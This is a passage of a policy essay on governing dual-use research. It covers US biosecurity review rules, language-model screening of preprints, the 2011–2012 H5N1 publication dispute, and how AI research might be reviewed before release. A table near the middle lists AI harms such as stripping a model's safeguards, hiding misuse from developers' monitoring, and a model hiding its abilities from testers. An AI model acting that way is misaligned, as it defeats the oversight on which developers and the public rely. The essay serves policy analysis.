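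The policy is in force, but its review system was still incomplete in late 2026. One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 120. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, uses the shorter deadline, which fell on 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the guidance and a new review body exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, listed no such guidance in late November and advised institutions to keep checking for it.

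### One review, step by step

Suppose a university microbiologist wants NIH money to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Once the system is running, the review should go as follows.

1. Before applying, the microbiologist compares the project with the definitions and states the conclusion in writing.
2. If the project might qualify, the microbiologist and the university's review committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with relevant expertise. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.
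3. If NIH is considering the project for funding, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that they stay outside the banned category. It can also restrict access to the laboratory, strengthen cybersecurity and require the authors to alert journal publishers before submitting a paper.
4. A single independent body for all federal agencies reviews the documents and advises NIH, normally within 90 days. If the project falls in the banned category, NIH cannot fund it. Otherwise NIH can fund it with the plan as a condition.
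5. The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the research may have moved into the banned category, the microbiologist must stop immediately and notify the university and NIH within 24 hours.

The 2014 process had no independent body. The university committee decided whether the work was DURC, and the university and the funder then agreed on a plan to do it more safely. Under the 2026 policy, a project that the review body considers dangerous cannot go ahead even with extra precautions, so much more depends on how reviewers interpret the definition.

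### What the rules miss

The policy works through federal funding. The U.S. Government only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt equivalent procedures, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting it later. A university that receives federal life-science funds must also check its privately funded projects and report the risky ones each year, but the policy does not ban them. As of December 2025, nobody had acted on GAO's recommendation to create a single federal body to evaluate the risks of high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out the same gap in the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

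This gap would matter far more in AI, because companies pay for nearly all frontier training themselves. A rule attached to research grants would cover university laboratories but miss the developers with the most advanced methods. An AI rule would therefore need another legal basis, such as a licence requirement or a condition on government contracts.

The process also depends on scientists reporting their own work. A researcher who answers "no" at the first step avoids months of review. The independent body may audit up to 25% of these negative answers each year, so at least three in four go unaudited. A researcher who lies can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and so can the university. An honest researcher can also answer incorrectly, because the test is whether experts would expect the project to lead to a banned outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". One expert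 may take that to mean 1% and another 10%.

The rules also weaken after the research is finished. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers but does not require it. Authors can also post a preprint, a version of the paper put online before journal review.

### Screening preprints with a language model

Software might find papers that their authors do not flag. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter searched them for the names of agents, technical procedures and policy terms taken from the 2024 US policy and an international export-control list. It kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

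The researchers then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score the newest 1,000 of these preprints from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The criteria covered the nine DURC effects, three features of enhanced pandemic pathogens and five kinds of sensitive detail, such as production methods. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The system flagged any preprint that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

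It flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 114 met a DURC criterion, 142 a pandemic-pathogen criterion and 53 a sensitive-detail criterion, and some met more than one. If the same share held for all 2,361, the system would flag about 550 preprints, roughly 1% of the original collection. That is about five a week over two years, which a small team of experts could read.

Nobody checked the 232 against human judgements on a large scale, so the number that were actually dangerous is unknown. The team ran the system on 500 preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 from a server for other sciences, and both groups scored close to zero. This shows that the system can tell papers about pathogens from papers about other subjects, but not that it can do the harder job of telling a risky pathogen paper from a harmless one.

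There are other reasons for caution. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave the same kind of filtered preprints an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags probably depends heavily on the model. Sharma and colleagues also measured the consistency of GPT-4.1's ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nine of the 17 criteria scored below 0.67, the usual minimum for exploratory work, and none reached 0.80, the level for reliable conclusions. The paper also changes the labels of some criteria, such as one called "host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another, so its counts for individual effects are hard to interpret.

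A preprint also needed to meet only one criterion to be flagged. The official definition of an enhanced pandemic pathogen required both a dangerous pathogen and an enhancement, but the study could flag a paper on a naturally occurring virus for the pathogen alone. The method is good enough to produce a reading list for experts but would be a poor basis for blocking a paper.

Software of this kind could also search AI papers, but it would need a list of what to look for. Biologists had been arguing about their own list since 2004.

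### Capability lists for biological AI models

Biological AI models have already changed what the lists describe. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines them as models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, instead of ordinary text. A model that helps design a treatment can sometimes also help make a virus more dangerous. These models can increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments.

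Rules about experiments cover this work poorly, because the user may not touch an organism until the design is finished. The U.S. Government policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a risky organism designed on a computer. It prohibits the computational work itself only if a foreign country, institution or person on a US list of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will instead set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

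In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) propose listing what a model can do. They draw on experience with dual-use research and ask which of its concerns also apply to models trained on biological data. They would give priority to capabilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and would have developers test for them before releasing a model.

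A DURC committee considers one project and predicts its outcome. With a capability list, evaluators instead test a finished model that thousands of people may use for projects nobody has described yet. They use the list to decide which tests to build, then measure what the model can do. This works because the harms are specific. Pannu and colleagues could draw on decades of work on dangerous pathogens to decide what to list, and a model that is bad at everything on the list can be released without much worry, however large it is.

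### A definition for AI on the same pattern

A general definition of AI research of concern could borrow NSABB's wording and cover research that experts can reasonably expect to yield methods, code or weights that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Several of the life-science effects have plausible counterparts in AI.

| Effect in life-science rules | Possible counterpart in AI |
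|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Gives a model new abilities in hacking or weapons development |
| Defeats a vaccine or treatment | Strips out a model's safeguards or defeats the filters around it |
| Helps an agent escape detection | Hides misuse from a developer's monitoring, or hides a model's abilities from testers |
| Makes an agent spread more easily | Lets people train or run a dangerous model on far fewer chips |
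| Recreates an extinct agent | Reproduces a withheld model's abilities from its outputs |

The life-science rules apply only when research involves both a dangerous agent and an effect of concern, because making a harmless microbe more stable is not a problem. Making a chess program cheaper to run is not a problem either, so an AI definition also has to say which models or research count as dangerous.

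One option is a **list of topics**, such as automated hacking or the removal of safeguards. Reviewers could apply it to a research proposal before work begins, and authors would know whether the rules covered their work. However, a list goes out of date, and authors can describe the same work in other terms. A rival could also learn from a detailed public list which topics the government considers most valuable.

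A **threshold of computation or model size** is easier to check. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for weights at 10^26 training operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts, so officials can decide early who needs closer attention. But officials can learn little about what a model is for from the amount of computation, and a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its field than a large general one.

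A **test of measured capability** assesses the danger directly, as the British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 did. It requires a working model, good tests and enough access to the model. Even then, a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

The three options disagree even about fairly simple cases.

| Research | Topic list | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Capability test |
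|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap way to strip safeguards from an open-weight model | Covered | Missed | Covered, if the model has dangerous abilities |
| A very large model with no dangerous abilities | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A small model that is unusually good at hacking | Covered, if developers describe it honestly | Missed | Covered |

A capability test is the best of the three for weights and hosted access, and a computation threshold can help officials decide which large models to test first. A topic list works tolerably well for methods that serve mainly harmful purposes, but algorithmic advances are harder to cover.

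### A training method that halves the cost

Suppose researchers at an American company invent a training method that halves the computation needed to reach any level of capability. They have tested it on small models, in runs of about 10^21 operations, and they want to publish it.

A topic list would require review of the paper only if it included "training efficiency", a topic that also covers better ways to filter data, faster arithmetic and a large share of ordinary machine-learning research. Officials could limit the topic to methods that at least double training efficiency, but progress often comes in smaller steps. Ten methods that each improve efficiency by 12% would together produce slightly more than a threefold gain, about a year's progress at the rate used in the delay examples, and none of them would need review. The researchers would also be measuring their own gain on small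 models, and it might be smaller or larger in a full-sized training run.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is 100,000 times too high to cover the method. The method also weakens the threshold, because a model that used to need 1.6 × 10^26 operations now needs 0.8 × 10^26 and is no longer covered, although it is just as capable. If methods improve threefold a year, officials would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25 after two years and about 4 × 10^23 after five to keep covering the same capabilities. Many more developers could afford training runs of that size.

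A capability test can't assess the method directly, because it can only be run on a model. A developer could train one model the old way and another the new way to the same level, and both would get the same score. If the developer spent its whole budget training with the new method, it would get a stronger model, which testers might find dangerous. But by then the method could already be public, and officials would learn only about that one model from the test.

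The three definitions do not work for the halving method because the life-science rules assume a link between a finding and a particular harm. To cause harm with the method, someone would still have to decide to build something dangerous, and would need a large data centre, a suitable dataset and months of work. The method therefore does not meet NSABB's "directly" condition. If officials dropped that condition, most research on training AI would qualify.

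A committee would also struggle to compare the risks with the benefits, because the method halves the cost of a model that finds new medicines and of one that breaks into networks. The committee would have to judge who was likely to use it. Reducing the risk would be just as hard. A microbiologist can often answer the same question with a safer strain or a different experiment, but this method has no safer version, because any description that friendly researchers could use would also work for everyone else.

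Biology has also coped with general-purpose advances, such as cheaper DNA synthesis, but not mainly through DURC review. Instead, the government asks companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and by July 2027 federally funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that comply, according to Harvard Medical School. This control applies to a physical product that users still need, however much they know. In AI, the equivalent product is computing power, which chip controls already cover, but a rival needs fewer chips each time researchers halve the computing power required.

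Since cheaper training is of little use to criminals, the main reason to withhold the method is to delay a rival. At the rates used in the delay examples, secrecy would keep the rival a little under five months further behind, until it finds the method or an equivalent. To decide whether that delay justifies secrecy, reviewers would need to know how many chips the rival has, how close its researchers are to the same idea, and how much American developers would lose if they could not read each other's work. A DURC committee of biologists and safety specialists has never had to answer such questions.

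## Review papers before publication, as with H5N1 flu

Rules on research proposals help only if somebody recognises a dangerous project before it starts. Nobody did so with two bird flu studies, and American officials learned the results only after the researchers submitted them to journals in 2011. Over the next eight months, advisers, two governments and the journals' editors had to decide what to do with the finished work. For the first time, NSABB advised against publishing papers in full, but it later reversed that advice.

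H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, and nearly everyone who has caught it had been in close contact with poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH paid for research into whether the virus could start to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. Both manuscripts had to cross a border, which made export-control law relevant.

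### The first review

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014) traces the review to White House national security staff, who saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS then asked NSABB for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge, represented the public on the board at the time. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* instead credits the journals' editors with asking for NSABB's opinion. Neither account traces the request to a routine check by the funder.

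NSABB began its review in October 2011 and voted in November. According to its acting chair, Paul Keim, in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the board unanimously opposed publishing either paper in full, then decided by a split vote to recommend shortened versions. These would report that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions.

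HHS endorsed this advice and sent it to the authors and editors in December. HHS could not order them to follow it, and had previously failed to dissuade a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns. Both journals chose to wait. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider removing details from the papers only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed those details could still get them.

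### A pause in research and a second vote

On 20 January 2012, about 40 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments on the transmissibility of H5N1. US agencies agreed to observe it too. The researchers later extended the pause and ended it in January 2013. The pause gave governments time to write rules for new experiments, but it did not affect the two sets of results that already existed.

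In February the WHO convened a small group of experts, who read the manuscripts and recommended publishing them in full, along with a plan for explaining the work to the public. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing* describes the group as prominent virologists and one bioethicist. NSABB also had lawyers, security specialists and public health experts. Imperiale (2012), a microbiologist who served on NSABB, thought this difference in membership helped explain why the two groups disagreed.

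Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their papers, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

The two sides disagreed about the virus itself as well as about how much risk to accept. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records the majority's view that neither paper seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain and that his paper could help someone misuse it in the near future.

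NSABB said it changed its advice because of the revised papers, new information about the virus in nature, and a classified briefing. It did not say how much each mattered. *Biological Security* (2012), the record of an April hearing by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, suggests the briefing mattered a great deal. Keim testified that intelligence officials left many members with the impression that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably do political harm. Most members were academic scientists. They could not examine the evidence behind this assessment, some of which had a higher classification than the briefing, and had to take it largely on faith.

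Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter to NIH that the process had favoured a way out of a difficult situation over a sound analysis of risks and benefits. Keim agreed that the choice of speakers was biased, since the main speakers were the authors, who wanted to publish, but he thought the board had coped. He pointed out that Fouchier had faced more than two hours of hard questions. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the research, rejected the criticism of the briefing.

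The board's options had also narrowed. Imperiale recalls that NIH told members the details could not be shared selectively, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Members who still preferred the first recommendation could no longer hope that it would get the full results to health officials. The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the first advice was wrong.

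HHS accepted the new recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment, which favoured full publication. Its editors said they would not consider removing key details or restricting readers in future cases. The editors of *Science* still supported an international system for sharing sensitive findings with people who needed them.

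### Why the plan to share the details with vetted readers failed

NSABB had proposed limited distribution because health officials in countries with outbreaks might use the details to recognise a dangerous change in the virus, but an attacker might use them to make one. If only approved scientists and officials could read the full papers, the public would get most of the benefit with less of the risk. HHS promised in December 2011 to set up such a system. According to NSABB's draft report, officials told the board in March that they had not found a workable mechanism but were still looking. Imperiale instead remembers them saying that it could not be done.

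Export control law was one obstacle to reviewing the papers. The fundamental research exclusion covers results that researchers intend to share openly, so Fouchier and Kawaoka lost its protection when they agreed to withhold details. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that American and Dutch controls applied to the manuscripts. Officials needed licences from both governments to let the foreign experts at NSABB's March meeting read the revised papers. The experts read paper copies, which they had to hand back.

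The plan would have needed similar permission for many of its intended readers, because H5N1 was circulating mainly outside the United States. Full publication did not need an American licence, so it was legally simpler than sharing the information with only a few hundred people.

A compulsory review can cause the same problem. The Congressional Research Service explains that research no longer counts as fundamental if its funder requires a national security review before publication. The university may then need licences for foreign members of its team, even if the reviewers raise no objections.

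The Freedom of Information Act would have complicated any system run by a US agency, because anyone can request an agency's records and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. There are exemptions for classified records and confidential business information, among others, but none that generally covers unclassified science just because it is dangerous. An agency that held the full manuscripts might have had to defend its refusal to release them in court. A journal or private university could have held them instead, since the Act covers only federal agencies, but it would still have needed export licences for foreign readers. It is unclear how much this problem mattered in 2012. Imperiale told NPR only that the board had heard about "various legal and security impediments".

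Classifying the papers would have avoided the problem with information requests, and American policy prescribed it. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive of 1985, federally funded fundamental research should be unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify results if national security requires control. Tu argues that NSABB's first recommendation departed from this policy by creating an undefined category between open and secret. But classification would have kept the papers from most of the foreign health officials the board wanted to reach, and American officials could not easily impose it on a laboratory in Rotterdam.

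The plan also risked offending the countries that supplied virus samples. Under a WHO agreement, countries provide flu viruses in return for a share in the benefits of research on them. The WHO group feared that some countries would stop sending samples if they could not see the results. Ehrlich confirms that several governments objected to the precedent.

Even without these legal and diplomatic obstacles, somebody would have had to decide who qualified, store the papers and punish leaks. Tu expected hundreds of scientists to qualify, and asked whether vetting would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the US government anthrax researcher whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Vetting probably would not have stopped him, but it could have excluded people with no scientific credentials, which would reduce the number of possible attackers without removing the most skilled.

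The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome these difficulties. The government already vets scientists who want to work with certain dangerous pathogens, and could have adapted that system. It had not done so before the papers arrived, and four months was too short to negotiate with other governments, change legal rules and choose readers.

Both the majority and the dissenters on NSABB asked for a permanent mechanism. In November 2012 the board's draft report listed four signs that an H5N1 study might need restricted communication:

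- The research makes a virus that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the results with little extra information and readily available skills and equipment.

A study could qualify without showing all four. The report left the design of the mechanism to later discussions.

### The Dutch export licence

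European Union rules on dual-use exports cover technical knowledge as well as goods, but exempt basic scientific research. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper and had no legal means of doing so other than the export rules. The Netherlands kept its restrictions after the United States lifted its own.

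The government had to act before Fouchier sent the revised manuscript to *Science*. He told NPR that once he formally submitted it, the journal would have a right to publish it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. If he sent it without a licence, he faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes him saying his team was convinced it did not need a permit. He considered the work basic research. On 23 April 2012 the Dutch government met with scientists, editors and representatives of international organisations to weigh the benefits and risks. PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012) reports that Fouchier eventually applied, while protesting that he should not have to. Henk Bleker,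 who was responsible for foreign trade, granted the licence on 27 April. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, ministers acknowledged that Fouchier had learned of the requirement very late.

Erasmus Medical Center then sued to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government, citing a UN Security Council resolution on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) took the ruling to mean that similar Dutch studies would also need permits.

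On 15 July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, so it had nothing left to sue over, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government was entitled to demand a licence.

The annulment removed the judgment in the government's favour without replacing it with one for the scientists. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer that the export-control system remained in place and did not amount to a ban on publishing. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, said in the 2015 article that most people still thought researchers had to apply for a licence. A scientist who wanted a ruling would have to go to court before getting a licence or after being refused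 one. That could delay a paper for years, and publishing first would risk prosecution.

Several practical questions also remained open. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist might not formally need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, but the journal would put the paper online, where foreigners could read it. The courts did not say what researchers could discuss by email or at conferences. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before anyone mentioned a licence.

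The definition of basic research was especially awkward for Fouchier because he had to present the work as a search for knowledge to claim the exemption, but he justified its risks by stressing its practical value for preventing and treating bird flu. Burns (2012), an export lawyer, points out that if publication is what makes research fundamental, a few scientists can free sensitive information from control by releasing it. Otherwise, officials need another test, and it is unclear what that test should be or who should apply it.

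### The arguments about publishing

The main argument for publication was that it would improve surveillance. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports Fouchier's claim that countries could respond aggressively if they found wild viruses with the changes he had identified. NSABB's majority agreed that the details could improve monitoring. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, replied at the Senate hearing that laboratories analysed very few samples quickly enough, and that officials would kill infected flocks whatever the analysis showed. The dissenters on NSABB added that natural viruses might change in other ways, so focusing on the laboratory results could distract investigators.

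Inglesby's objection was about the short term, and it has weakened. Genetic sequencing has become much cheaper, and health agencies now check H5N1 samples for changes associated with spread among mammals. But only the laboratories that do the checking need the details, so surveillance is a strong argument against withholding the results from everyone but a weaker one against limited distribution.

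Supporters also expected the papers to help with **vaccine preparation**, for example by showing which strains to use and whether to keep larger stockpiles. Inglesby argued that manufacturers could make H5N1 vaccines without this research. Kawaoka's team did find that existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against its virus, but a shortened paper could have reported that useful finding, so the vaccine argument does little to justify publishing the methods.

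Many people also **already knew** the results. Tu notes that scientists outside the two laboratories had become familiar with the methods. He quotes the biologist Richard Ebright, who wanted such research to stop altogether, as calling publication controls "utterly futile". Ebright's judgment is too strong if most outsiders knew the outcome but not enough to repeat the work. But the reviews gave the full manuscripts to more people, including NSABB's members and the WHO group.

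Critics feared **deliberate misuse**, but Fouchier thought terrorists would choose one of many easier methods, and the Congressional Research Service noted that even someone with the published paper would need considerable skill. Inglesby stressed how great the harm could be. Seasonal flu infects about a billion people a year, and H5N1 had killed nearly 60% of patients in confirmed cases. A virus that spread like seasonal flu and was a hundredth as deadly as H5N1 would still kill about six million people. Nobody is known to have misused either paper since 2012, but this is only mildly reassuring, because even a small annual chance of such an attack would matter.

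Publication could also lead to laboratory accidents if more teams repeated or extended the work. Inglesby pointed to researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and China who had accidentally infected themselves with SARS. American policy later moved towards the critics on this point, with the funding pause of 2014, the special reviews from 2017 and the funding ban of 2026. These measures restrict experiments, but none gives the government a general power to stop a journal from publishing the results.

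With so much uncertainty, the outcome depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. NSABB favored openness and would restrict a paper only if someone could directly misuse it to cause significant harm soon, or if the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. Imperiale would require researchers to show that the risks of releasing their results are insignificant. Fouchier's paper passed NSABB's test by 12 votes to 6, but would have had trouble passing Imperiale's.

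### Where the procedure failed

NIH could have raised the issue years earlier. The biologist Roger Brent pointed out in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) that flu researchers had spoken publicly since at least 2004 of trying to make an H5N1 virus that could spread between people. NSABB had proposed its DURC criterion in 2007. Yet NIH did not recognise the security implications of the results until the researchers submitted their papers. Fouchier had met the laboratory safety rules and had advised on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, so he had little reason to expect publication to be a problem.

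Reviewers who see a study before it begins can ask for a safer design, which is no longer possible once the manuscript is finished. Keim explained that the board was less worried by Kawaoka's study because his team had worked with a less virulent virus. The team made that choice before the experiments began, and it did more to get the paper published in full than any later edit.

Early screening also need not be very burdensome. After the government introduced its first DURC policy in March 2012, NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins and designated 10 as DURC, seven of which involved flu. By contrast, NSABB's members spent thousands of hours reviewing the two H5N1 manuscripts, by Imperiale's estimate.

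But funders cannot foresee every result. In 2001 Australian scientists working on pest control unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. A review of their proposal would probably have missed the danger. Researchers therefore need to report surprising results during the work, before they give talks or circulate drafts.

The H5N1 process also depended on cooperation, because most of the bodies involved had no power to stop a paper.

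| Body | Decision | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB | Withhold details in 2011; publish both papers in 2012 | None; it advised the US government |
| HHS | Endorsed NSABB's advice both times | None over the journals, but it funded the research |
| WHO expert group | Publish both papers in full | None |
| Dutch government | Granted an export licence | A licence requirement for Fouchier's paper, never fully tested in court |
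| *Science* and *Nature* | Waited, then published | Each could reject the paper it had received |

American officials had some influence in Rotterdam because NIH funded the work. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* notes that even foreign recipients had to comply with NIH policies and relevant US regulations. Tu suspected that researchers and journals could not easily defy an agency that gave out so much money. A privately funded scientist would have had less reason to wait and could have posted the results online without involving a journal.

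Paying for the research also gave NIH a conflict of interest, because it managed NSABB. Osterholm accused NIH of steering the second review. Ehrlich proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget and could convene itself. Under this proposal, the agency that had funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it. In the Netherlands, the Royal Academy recommended a permanent commission to advise scientists. The government rejected this in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and that export control was only one aspect of the problem.

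Confidentiality also damaged the board. NSABB could not discuss the manuscripts publicly without revealing what it was trying to protect. Ehrlich recalls that inaccurate leaks and reports hurt its credibility, and that members could not correct them without breaking their promise of secrecy.

Finally, neither government could clear both papers on its own. American officials cleared Fouchier's manuscript for publication while Dutch officials were still threatening him with prison if he sent it. If the Dutch had refused him a licence, they would have held back his results but not Kawaoka's, which came from Wisconsin and appeared in a British journal five days after Fouchier got his licence.

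## Set up publication review for AI research

Unlike the bird flu papers, most frontier AI research has no government funder and no journal that could hold it back. A review of AI findings therefore needs a different reviewer and probably needs to start earlier.

### Reviewers, timing and outcomes

| Reviewer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Knows the work best | Wants to publish and may not see the danger |
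| Laboratory | Sees results early and can tell staff to wait | Has commercial reasons to hide some results and advertise others |
| Conference or journal | Can apply one rule to many laboratories | Often receives a paper after its authors have posted it |
| Independent board | Has no stake in the result | Needs confidential access, and someone else to enforce its decisions |
| Government | Knows most about rivals and can classify its own research | Faces constitutional limits and has little power over foreign authors |

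As with the flu studies, reviewers can change a project's design only before it starts, when they have to guess the result. The best time to hold back a method is before the paper is submitted, when reviewers know the result and few other people do.

Reviewers can allow full release, delay it, remove details, give the details only to vetted readers, or keep the whole finding secret. A delay helps if someone will use the time, for instance to fix a flaw. Removing details helps if the result is harmless but the instructions for reproducing it are not. Neither option suits a training method that halves the cost of reaching any capability, because there is no flaw to fix and the instructions are themselves the result.

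### What AI developers do

OpenAI ran the first prominent experiment in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but withheld the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the versions from smallest to largest, finishing in November.

OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and at first gave its larger weights only to researchers who asked by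 email, then released them to everyone several months later. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so the episode is little evidence of how to release a dangerous one.

The GPT-2 debate was about safety, but much of the secrecy since then has been commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot quotes a passage from the report in which one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the 2017 transformer papers now. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

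The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how far such an embargo would set a rival back. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that received every advance six months late would need about 1.7 times as much computation to compensate. If its computation also doubled each year, it would fall a little under four months further behind. This delay is an upper limit, because it assumes that every leading laboratory has the same embargo and that nobody leaks or rediscovers anything.

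Commercial review can also suppress results that have nothing to do with security. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind researchers said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Limits on staff also extend beyond papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are growing frustrated with legally binding restrictions on what they can say.

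Many AI companies publish hardly any papers. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (Xu Yue, 2026) describes a study of 317 AI start-ups that had each reached a value above $1 billion, conducted by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team. More than half had never had an employee as first or corresponding author of a paper. Even at OpenAI, which received almost 40% of the citations in the study, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers as first or corresponding author. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, in which many companies describe their models. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, explains in the same article that drug companies can patent what they publish, but AI companies gain little from disclosure.

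These start-ups produced only about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. A rule that covered only them would exempt almost all of the literature, although a few company papers matter far more than the average university paper. The start-ups also already have a commercial reason to keep their most valuable methods secret. A government review would therefore most affect universities and developers that publish as a matter of policy.

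### Anthropic's redactions as a publication decision

A company can also review what outsiders write about it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and received data on its training runs, its use of computation and the test scores of its unreleased models. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information.

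Anthropic cut most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop AI research from speeding up further. Outsiders need that analysis to forecast the next year.

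The arrangement is better than silent redaction because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might therefore reach a different conclusion, but outside experts can't see the evidence.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how omissions can change a reader's impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of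 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

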